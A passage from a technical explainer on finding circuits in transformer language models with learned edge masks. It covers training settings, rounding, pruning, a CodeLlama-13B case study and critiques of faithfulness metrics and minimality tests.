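The unmodified model then runs on both prompts in each pair, to supply the replacement values and the output distribution that the circuit should match. Neither changes during training, so a program can compute them once and store them. For GPT-2 small, with prompts of 64 tokens and 32-bit numbers, the replacements take about 31 MB per prompt, or 6 GB for 200 prompts. With a larger dataset or model, recomputing them at every step is easier.

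The optimiser receives only the mask logits and the two multipliers of the sparsity penalty, so the model's weights stay fixed. Dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training, also has to be off. Many implementations switch it on automatically when training starts. Bhaskar and colleagues turned it off because it made the optimisation noisy. With dropout on, even a circuit that kept every edge would differ from the full model.

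Masks usually start mostly open, because the task loss gives no gradient for a route broken in several places. Li and Janson start every logit at the same value. Gao and colleagues draw the starting values at random around a centre that their automatic tuner sets.

### The training run

The table lists the settings for this run and for a much larger one on CodeLlama-13B.

| Setting | GPT-2 small, IOI | CodeLlama-13B |
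|---|---|---|
| Edges | 32,491 | 3,872,820 |
| Training steps | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Batch size | 32 | 1 |
| Learning rate for the masks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Learning rate for the multipliers | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Steps over which the sparsity target rises | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| Final edge target | Up to 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Final node target | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| Hardware | One A100 or H100 GPU | 32 H100 GPUs |
| Time per run | About 45 minutes | About 35 hours |

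At each step, the program draws 32 pairs, samples a value for every mask and runs the masked network. It adds the KL divergence to the sparsity penalty, computes the gradients and updates the logits and multipliers with the Adam optimiser. Over 3,000 steps, it draws each of the 200 training pairs about 480 times.

Mask logits can be trained with a learning rate of 0.8 because they don't need much precision. The same rate would ruin most networks if it applied to their weights. Adam's steps are typically no larger than the learning rate, so a logit can cross the whole range where its noise-free mask is strictly between 0 and 1 (about $-2.4$ to $2.4$) in six steps. An edge can therefore leave the circuit and return several times during a run.

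The sparsity target stops rising 500 steps before the end of training, which gives the remaining masks time to settle. Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated the circuit every 64 steps but always reported the final version. Choosing the version with the lowest KL divergence would be a mistake because it would favour early versions that still have most of their edges.

Anyone reproducing the run has to decide whether to penalize the node masks, because Bhaskar and colleagues are inconsistent about this. In the main text, they apply the sparsity penalty only to the edge masks and describe a separate penalty on node masks as a change for CodeLlama-13B. But their GPT-2 settings also include node targets, such as 0.72 for IOI, which would have no purpose without a node penalty.

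### Rounding the mask

Training gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, and the circuit consists of the edges whose values are above a threshold. The simplest threshold is 0.5. For a hard concrete mask without noise, this means keeping every edge whose logit is above 0.

A fixed threshold can also be much more lenient. Haider and colleagues keep a part if its logit satisfies

$$\phi \;>\; \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} \;=\; -1.58,$$

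which is the point at which the random mask is as likely to be exactly zero as not. At this logit, the noise-free mask is only about 0.10. The rule can therefore take a part that let through a tenth of its signal and restore it to full strength.

Bhaskar and colleagues instead search for the threshold. They average all the mask values and treat the result as the share of edges to keep. For example, an average of 0.03 over GPT-2 small's edges means keeping about 975. They then use binary search to find the threshold that leaves that number, raising it when too many edges are above it and lowering it when too few are. The thresholds usually ended up between 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher can also set the share directly to compare circuits of exactly the same size.

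Rounding does little harm if nearly every mask is already close to 0 or 1, but it can do more if many masks have middling values. Suppose five heads each add 1 to the lead of "Juana" over "Kristi" in the raw scores, and a sixth head subtracts 2 to prevent overconfidence. The full model's lead is 3. Training closes the edge from the sixth head and leaves the other five masks at 0.64, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56. These add up to 3, so the partly open circuit matches the model exactly. An L1 penalty doesn't push training to change this, because the penalty is the same for five masks averaging 0.6 as for three masks at 1.

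The table shows what happens after rounding, with probabilities and KL divergences computed as if the two names were the only possible answers.

| Rounding | Edges kept | Lead of "Juana" | Probability of "Juana" | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Five, partly open | 3 | 0.953 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.05 |
| Binary search (threshold about 0.59) | 3 | 3 | 0.953 | 0 |
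| Threshold 0.61 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.03 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The binary search works here because the six masks average 0.5, so it keeps three edges, and any three of the five heads give the right lead. It can still keep the wrong edges when edges depend on each other. Suppose a signal can reach the output by two routes, each with two edges in a row, and training stops with masks of 0.7 and 0.3 on one route and 0.35 and 0.65 on the other. The average is again 0.5, so the search keeps two of the four edges, the ones at 0.7 and 0.65. These lie on different routes, so both routes are now broken, although each let part of the signal through before rounding.

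To find out whether this has happened, a researcher can run the validation prompts through the network twice, once with the noise-free masks and once with the rounded ones, and compare the KL divergences. Accuracy is a poor substitute, since "Juana" stays ahead in every row of the table except the last. The researcher can also vary the threshold. If the masks are close to 0 or 1, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives almost the same circuit, so a large change in the number of edges or in the KL divergence means that many masks have intermediate values. The range of thresholds in Bhaskar and colleagues' searches suggests that their runs left at least some masks with such values.

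*Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) studies the same problem in networks built from logic gates, which also train with soft choices that later become hard ones. The accuracy lost in the switch is called the discretization gap. In a six-layer image classifier, the gap shrank as more of the layers switched to hard choices during training, while the others could still adapt. A circuit search could round and freeze the masks in some layers partway through the run. It is unclear how well this would work, because only the remaining masks could still adapt.

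### Removing dangling edges and testing the circuit

A rounded circuit can contain edges that don't lie on any complete path from the prompt to the output. Li and Janson call these dangling edges and remove them. In the example of the two broken routes, both surviving edges are dangling.

There are two cases. If a component has no outgoing edges left, its output goes nowhere, so its incoming edges can go too. If a component has no incoming edges left, the result depends on the ablation. Under interchange ablation, the component receives only values from the corrupted prompt and produces the same output $\tilde y_j$ as in the corrupted run. Its outgoing edges then carry

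$$z\,\tilde y_j + (1-z)\,\tilde y_j = \tilde y_j$$

whether they are open or closed, so removing them doesn't change anything. Under zero ablation, a component without inputs can still output a constant because of its bias terms, and closing its outgoing edges replaces that constant with zero. The KL divergence can therefore change. Removing one edge can leave another one dangling, so the program repeats the check until it finds no more.

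The last step is to run the cleaned circuit on the test prompts, with every mask at exactly 0 or 1 and no noise. The reported edge count should also come from this version, because dangling edges do nothing and counting them makes the circuit look larger than the computation it performs. If the search aimed for a certain number of edges, any dangling edges used up part of that number.

### A case study on CodeLlama-13B

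Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on a model with 13 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 small, to find out whether it solves a task the same way from an instruction as from examples. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", which is False. In the instruction prompt, they told the model to evaluate the expression as True or False. In the few-shot prompt, they instead gave it three solved examples. The dataset had 3,840 expressions for training, 767 for validation and 3,070 for testing, each with three to six True or False values.

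Each run took about 1,120 GPU-hours, roughly 1,500 times as much as a run on GPT-2 small. To fit the model in memory, they split it across the GPUs, used 16-bit numbers and recomputed many intermediate values in the backward pass instead of storing them. They trained one circuit for each prompt style, then tested each circuit, and the edges the two circuits share, on both styles.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement with the model, instruction | Agreement with the model, few-shot |
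|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Each circuit uses less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own prompt style. Agreement on individual prompts is less impressive, as the instruction circuit gives a different answer from the model on 10% of them. If all the answers are True or False, then on about 6.4% of the prompts the circuit must be wrong where the model is right, and on about 3.6% the reverse. These differences partly cancel in the accuracy. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that they come from 400 prompts rather than the whole test set. A sample of that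 size has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences in the table may be noise.

The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the instruction circuit and 44.6% of the few-shot circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share 0.4 edges on average, so the overlap is about 1,660 times what chance would give. Bhaskar and colleagues put this figure at over 1,700 and conclude that the same mechanism explains much of the model's performance with both prompts. But random circuits are an easy standard to beat, because both circuits have to read an expression and output True or False, and the edges that do this would probably overlap even if the steps in between were different. With only one run per prompt style, we also don't know how much two circuits for the same prompts would overlap.

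Testing each circuit on the other prompt style gives better evidence. The few-shot circuit is 6.25 points less accurate than the full model on prompts with instructions, and the instruction circuit is 14.75 points less accurate on prompts with examples. So the few-shot circuit seems to contain most of what the model needs for both styles, while the instruction circuit lacks something that the model uses when it gets examples. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly say that the shared edges leave part of the performance unexplained.

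Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small part of the few-shot circuit, which was too large to draw in full. In an expression such as "True or False", one head in layer 8 attends from "or" to the value before it. A head in layer 10 attends from the second value to "or" and takes the first head's output as input. Together, the heads have access to both values and the operation, so Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads compute the expression's value. The same attention pattern appears when the left side is a long expression in brackets whose value the model may not have computed yet. The researchers speculate that the model guesses this value, continues with the guess and checks it later, which would let it do several steps in parallel. They didn't test this by intervening on the heads.

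A circuit small enough to read can be too inaccurate to be useful. Bhaskar and colleagues show a GPT-2 small circuit for choosing "he" or "she" that has only about 70 edges, with 99.79% removed. Its accuracy was 55%.

### Filtering the edges before training

Edge Pruning spends part of each run on edges that a much faster method could rule out. HAP, the hybrid method from *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, therefore runs EAP first, which takes seconds on GPT-2 small with a few hundred prompts. HAP sets a low cut-off to keep most plausible edges, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest.

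On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges removed, the results were:

| Method | Time | KL from the model | Raw-score gap between the names | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | Not reported | 3.13 | 0.698 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 0.190 | 3.48 | 0.772 |
| HAP | 1,579 s | 0.188 | 3.42 | 0.759 |

The reported speed-up of 46% means HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning. The KL divergence was practically the same, and the other two scores were slightly lower.

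The main danger of a pre-filter is that it scores each edge in the intact model, where some necessary edges seem to do nothing. The IOI circuit has four heads that keep the name-copying heads from attending to the repeated name "Kristi". EAP gives these four heads low scores and loses some of them at high sparsity. HAP kept all four because its cut-off was low. But lowering the cut-off does not help when an edge scores exactly zero, as the edges from the two heads in the OR network do. A strict filter would remove both heads, and training could not bring them back.

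A researcher can catch that mistake by measuring the KL divergence of the filtered graph before training. If the divergence is well above zero, the filter has removed something the task needs. This check would miss backup heads, because removing them has little effect while the heads they stand in for are still there.

It isn't entirely clear how strict HAP's filter is. The main text describes a search restricted to the edges EAP selects, but the appendix describes rescaling the scores to between $-1$ and 1 and using them as the starting mask logits. With Edge Pruning's usual stretch and temperature, an edge that starts at $-1$ still has a non-zero mask in about 64% of draws, so training could easily bring it back. If the filter only sets these starting values, it is much safer than a permanent cut, but then it is hard to explain why training takes half the time. The experiments cover only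 one task and one small model and use an untuned cut-off, so HAP is still untested on the large models for which a pre-filter would save the most.

### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one's

Shao and colleagues try to avoid searching the large model for every new task. In their method, Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (April 2026), the learned matrix $W$ turns a small model's importance scores into scores for a larger one:

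$$\hat{\mathbf s}_{\text{large}} = \mathbf s_{\text{small}}\,W .$$

For Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, $W$ has 528 rows, one for each head or MLP in the small model, and 700 columns, one for each in the large model. Training adjusts $W$ by running the large model with the predicted masks, so it doesn't require a known circuit for that model. Once $W$ is trained, a new task requires only the small model's scores and one matrix multiplication. The result ranks whole components but doesn't show which edges connect them.

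To test the rankings, Shao and colleagues keep the top-ranked components of the large model, measure how much of its performance remains, and average this over a range of circuit sizes. Higher averages are better. The table compares predictions for tasks left out of $W$'s training with scores computed directly on the large model by a gradient method similar to EAP. Each number is an average over six tasks for Llama-3 and five for Qwen-2.5.

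| Small and large model | Untrained $W$ | Predicted scores | Direct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The predictions beat the direct scores only for the first pair, where the direct scores are poor. Shao and colleagues think gradient scores are sometimes cleaner in the smaller model, which would explain how predictions can beat direct scores. For Qwen-2.5, the predictions are barely better than those from an untrained matrix. Shao and colleagues also do not compare the predictions with a mask trained on the large model, which might do better than both the predictions and the gradient scores.

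There is good evidence that some information carries over between the first pair of models. Matching components by their relative depth did no better than an untrained matrix on any task. Shuffling the small model's scores before the multiplication usually removed most of the benefit, but on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the shuffled scores still reached 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real ones. Much of the gain on that task therefore seems to come from $W$ favouring components that are useful for many tasks, whatever the small model's scores are.

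The method saves computation only if a researcher reuses $W$. Training $W$ takes many runs of the large model on clean and corrupted prompts, and the training sets for the left-out tasks had about 31,000 to 65,000 examples. For a single task, training a mask directly on the large model probably takes less computation, because it requires learning 700 numbers instead of the 369,600 in $W$.

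## Scoring a finished mask

Researchers usually start by measuring the trained circuit's KL divergence from the full model. A low value shows that the circuit's outputs resemble the model's, but only on the chosen prompts and under the chosen ablation. It doesn't show whether the rest of the model could also do the task, whether every edge in the circuit is necessary, or whether the model relies on those edges. These questions need separate tests, and a circuit that passes one can fail another.

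### Faithfulness and accuracy on new prompts

The basic test measures the KL divergence on prompts held out from training. These prompts usually come from the same templates as the training prompts, so passing is weak evidence that the mask works on other wordings of the task.

Passing a faithfulness test also doesn't prove that the model relies on the circuit. A commenter on *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* suspects that a search can get almost any output from very few nodes, because it can remove important nodes whose effects cancel out. Even so, faithfulness is a better test than resemblance to a published circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared EAP with EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Both methods found most of the nodes in earlier circuits, but EAP's circuits were less faithful.

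Researchers often also report agreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model have the same top prediction. On the Greater-Than task, where many answers are valid, Bhaskar and colleagues instead measure how similarly the circuit and the model rank the endings 00 to 99. These scores ignore changes in probability that leave the order the same, so they can be high even when the KL divergence is large.

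Task accuracy compares the circuit's output with the correct answer instead of with the model's output. A high score shows that the circuit can do the task, though perhaps by a different method from the model's. On some task scores, a circuit can also do well without doing the task. One Greater-Than score, for a war that began in 1743, is the total probability of the endings 44 to 99 minus that of 00 to 42. A circuit that always predicts 99 gets the maximum score of 1. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also compare only the ten endings on either side of 43, and on that score the same circuit gets 0.

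### Averaging over prompts

For IOI, a common score is the share of the model's gap between the two names that the circuit recovers. If $m_i$ is the model's gap in raw scores on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ is the circuit's, the share is $c_i/m_i$. There are two ways to combine many prompts, and they can give very different results:

| | Model's gap | Circuit's gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
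| Prompt B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average of the two shares | | | 295% |
| Ratio of the average gaps | 2.05 | 2.05 | 100% |

The circuit misses by 0.4 on both prompts. On prompt B this looks enormous because the model itself barely prefers either name. The ratio of averages gives such prompts less weight:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_k m_k}\cdot\frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

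Here prompt A gets about 98% of the weight.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a similar ratio, which divides the circuit's change in output between the corrupted and the clean prompt by the model's change. They found that scores tend to be worse on prompts where the model's own change is small, and concluded that extremely poor scores on single prompts often come from how the ratio is defined, not from a defect in the circuit. This is a good reason not to average the ratios. But the ratio of averages can hide errors. It gives this circuit 100% even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts, because the errors cancel. The average absolute error, 0.4 in the example, avoids both problems.

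### How much the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace the output of a whole node, the signal on one edge, or the signal along a complete path
- the replacement value
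- which token positions to ablate
- whether to put corrupted signals into a clean run or clean signals into a corrupted run
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same six choices.

Some of these choices change what the test measures. For example, a researcher can run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run it on the corrupted prompt and restore the clean outputs of the circuit's components. Both methods measure how well the circuit reproduces the model. But in the second method, clean signals can also travel along edges that aren't in the circuit, so it is a weaker test of those edges.

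The best-known IOI circuit shows how this affects a published score. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes, which leaves every connection between the surviving heads in place, and reported that it recovers 87% of the model's gap. According to an online post, also titled *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the score rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean replacement values, and about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. The post's explanation is that a mean over a few prompts still points towards particular wrong names, while a mean over many prompts only removes information. The circuit also scores higher when the repeated name comes first.

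Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. So a score like 87% means little without a full description of the ablation procedure, and comparing two circuits is only fair if both were tested with the same procedure.

### What counts as a good score

A score also needs a reference point. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, provide several in the form of statistical tests. They applied them to six published circuits. Two came from the Tracr compiler, so the correct answer was known, and both passed the three strictest tests (equivalence, independence and minimality). The other four were:

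- **Induction:** a small transformer repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of a word, as in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which continues with "ley".
- **Docstring:** another small transformer predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.
- **IOI and Greater-Than:** both circuits are in GPT-2 small.

| Test | What passing requires | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-Than |
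|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the model on about half the prompts | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Every edge matters more than most edges known to be irrelevant | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Partial necessity, against the rest of the model | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing random edges outside it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
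| Partial necessity, against the whole model | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing random edges from anywhere | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

(A caption in the paper describes a tick as a rejected hypothesis, but for the three strictest tests a circuit passes when the hypothesis survives.)

The equivalence test counts how often a circuit gets a higher task score than the model, and the circuit fails if the true share of prompts is clearly outside 40% to 60%. The IOI circuit scored higher than the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three on 3% to 10%. This is strong evidence that the circuits lack something that helps with the task. However, the test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest passes.

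Shi and colleagues call their less strict test sufficiency. It compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits, which they build from complete paths between input and output so that each at least carries a signal. To pass, the circuit has to be more faithful than 90% of all such random circuits, and showing this with a sample of 100 requires beating at least 96 of them.

A circuit can easily beat random circuits of the same size, because a random circuit almost always lacks something essential. The published circuits passed much harder versions of this test. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of them. These results are less impressive than they sound. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps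 each edge with a probability of 0.9, the random circuit keeps all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. A pass therefore shows that the circuit contains an unusually useful set of edges, but not that the set is complete or that no other set would do as well.

### Removing the circuit

If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, the complement should fail at that task. Shi and colleagues' independence test checks whether the complement's scores are statistically related to the full model's scores across prompts. They shuffle the model's scores many times to estimate how strong a relationship could arise by chance. For the induction circuit, the observed relationship was well within the range expected by chance ($p = 0.669$). The relationship was stronger than chance would explain for IOI and docstring ($p = 0.01$ for both) and for Greater-Than ($p < 0.001$).

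A failure shows that some information about the task survives outside the circuit, though possibly very little. A pass is harder to interpret, partly because the induction dataset has only 40 text sequences. That may be too few to detect a weak relationship, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their test misses one. Unrelated scores can also be high. A complement that gave the right answer with the same confidence on every prompt would pass, although it could do the whole task. The complement's accuracy should therefore be reported with the test result.

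The partial necessity tests measure how much damage removing the circuit does compared with removing random edges. Oddly, on IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the whole model's signals with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This happened with interchange ablation but not with zero ablation. A likely reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, which can push the output further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with interchange ablation.

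### Checking for unnecessary parts

The simplest minimality test removes each edge in turn and measures how much the circuit's score changes. It is hard to decide how small the change must be for an edge to count as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that this path is irrelevant, and measure the change when they remove one of its edges. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times to estimate what changes to expect from irrelevant edges. An edge in the circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't change the score noticeably more than removing an irrelevant edge does. They also correct for the number of edges tested, since a circuit with hundreds of edges would otherwise fail by chance.

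They then removed edges from the published circuits cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. Removing about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the IOI circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. The docstring result is unclear because the circuit is minimal according to the main text, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

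If a researcher tested edges only one at a time, both heads of the OR network would look unnecessary, even though the network needs one of them. The researcher should therefore repeat the test after each removal.

The opposite mistake, keeping useless parts, is also possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which a network should output $x_2$, and a circuit combines three parts with outputs $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The combination is an exclusive OR, which is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any single part gives a wrong answer, so the circuit passes the single-part test. But removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves the right answer, so two of the three parts are useless.

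Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer parts |

Most tests of a finished mask check the second level at best. Even if a circuit is subset-minimal, a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the model.

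### Whether important edges stay important

Bhaskar and colleagues test something that output scores leave out, which is whether an edge plays a similar role in the circuit and in the full model. For each edge $e$ in a circuit $\mathcal C$ of a model $\mathcal G$, they remove it from the model and, separately, from the circuit, and measure

$$m_e = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathcal G}\,\|\,p_{\mathcal G\setminus e}\big), \qquad c_e = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathcal G}\,\|\,p_{\mathcal C\setminus e}\big).$$

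If the circuit works like the model, edges with a high $m_e$ should also have a high $c_e$. In one Edge Pruning circuit for each of four tasks, with 96% to 99% of the edges removed, every edge that was important to the model was also important to the circuit, and the relationship between $m_e$ and $c_e$ was almost linear.

The exceptions were edges that made no difference to the model but a small difference to the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuit may lack backup components, so it can't compensate for a missing edge as the model does. Part of the difference may also come from the measure, because even if an edge does nothing in the circuit, its $c_e$ equals the circuit's divergence from the model, which is rarely zero.

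This check gives good evidence against a circuit built mainly from edges the model ignores. But it covers only edges inside the circuit, so it can't detect edges the search missed. It also removes one edge at a time, so an edge with a backup can look unimportant in the model even if the model normally uses it. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend using the full model to confirm any insight drawn from a circuit.

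### Guarantees for every input in a region

All these tests use a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model on every input in a continuous region. They start from a set of images $x_j$ and require

$$\|f_{\mathcal C}(z) - f_{\mathcal G}(z)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x_j\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $f_{\mathcal C}$ and $f_{\mathcal G}$ are the outputs of the circuit and the model. In words, if someone changes the pixels of one of these images by at most $\epsilon$, the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$. The removed parts have a fixed value, which is zero in the experiments.

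To prove this, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then bound the difference between the two outputs using a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region. A second type of guarantee holds the image fixed and varies the replacement values. It covers every combination of values that the removed parts would have as another input varies over a region, so the circuit doesn't depend on a favorable choice of replacement values.

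Hadad and colleagues used the proof in a greedy search that removes a part only if the guarantee still holds. For comparison, they ran the same search with a check on sampled inputs instead of the proof. The table gives the results for the first type of guarantee, averaged over 100 circuits per dataset.

| Images | Parts in the circuit, sampled check | Parts in the circuit, proof | Sampled circuits that meet the guarantee | Time with proof |
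|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

Each sampled search took less than a second. A circuit with a guarantee therefore has a few more parts and takes much longer to find. Most circuits that looked faithful on the sampled inputs were unfaithful on some nearby input, or the verifier couldn't rule that out.

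The same work gives a lower bound on circuit size. The researchers look for small sets of parts such that every faithful circuit contains at least one part from each set. The smallest faithful circuit must then have at least as many parts as the smallest selection that includes a part from every set. Some of the greedy circuits were exactly this size, so they were as small as possible. The argument requires that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove this for certain combinations of their two guarantees, but it doesn't hold for ordinary faithfulness scores. For example, when Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness sometimes improved.

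These guarantees are still far from being usable on language models. The networks tested are small image classifiers from a verification competition, and their circuits are made of neurons or image filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Text also suits this kind of region poorly, because most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. The proof is about outputs, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the circuit.

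### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A researcher who trains several masks of the same size will usually keep the one with the lowest KL divergence. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this picks the worse circuit. They score each circuit in two ways:

- **Validation faithfulness, $F$:** the negative KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, so higher is better.
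- **Held-out behaviour, $Q$:** the share of answers that match the model's on 100 other prompts, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, any year ending above the starting one counts.

They always compute $Q$ with interchange ablation, using three randomly chosen partner prompts for each test prompt. For $F$ they try interchange, mean and zero ablation. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher $F$ and the other has the higher $Q$. Ranking each pair at random would misrank about half of them.

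The first experiment used edited versions of published or known circuits, to rule out any influence from a search method. Each edit replaced between one part and 75% of the circuit's parts and kept its size the same. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and acronym prediction, plus ten from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known circuits. With interchange ablation, $F$ misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. With zero ablation, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. The circuits that $F$ wrongly scored higher were on average 25.5 percentage points worse by $Q$.

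Zero ablation can do better than mean ablation, though. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions, zero ablation misranked 3.9% of the pairs and mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP. Edge-SP is an edge-based version of subnetwork probing and the only one of the four that learns a mask. The table shows how often $F$ misranked two circuits from the same method on the language-model tasks, with the average loss in $Q$ for the misranked pairs in brackets.

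| Method | Interchange | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Changing the formula for $F$ made little difference. With interchange ablation, the gap in raw scores misranked 16.4% of all such pairs and the gap in probabilities 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for the KL divergence.

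Geng and colleagues blame context distortion, their term for the unfamiliar inputs that ablation gives to a circuit's parts. One circuit may perform better on these inputs than another without being a better description of the model.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the preferred circuit was at least 0.5 points worse by $Q$ and the misranking also appeared on the held-out prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some edges outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of edges and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked under interchange ablation. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of edges, typically the excluded inputs of a single component.

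### Whether the worse circuit is really worse

The study's conclusion depends on $Q$ being the better measure, but $Q$ is also computed under ablation. When $F$ uses interchange ablation too, both scores put the circuit in the same kind of artificial setting and differ only in the prompts and in what they compare. The KL divergence is sometimes the more sensible measure. Suppose the model gives "Juana" a probability of 0.52 and "Kristi" 0.48. A circuit with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but gives a different answer, while one with 0.90 and 0.10 gives the same answer but has a divergence of 0.47. The second circuit scores better on $Q$, although the first clearly matches the model more closely.

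Many of the differences in $Q$ are also small. Among the edited circuits on the language-model tasks, the median loss under interchange ablation was one percentage point. With 100 test prompts and three partners each, that usually means a different answer in three of 300 runs, a difference that another sample of prompts could easily reverse. Only 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a loss of at least 5 points, so the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% probably include many pairs that are practically tied.

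The losses under zero ablation are too large to dismiss in this way, but here $F$ and $Q$ use different ablations. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero and interchange ablation rank the circuits very differently, much as Miller and colleagues would expect, but not which ranking is right. Someone looking for a subgraph that works on its own would trust zero ablation and reject $Q$. Greater-Than is also the one task where $Q$ doesn't measure agreement with the model, because a circuit gets full credit for a valid year that the model wouldn't have chosen.

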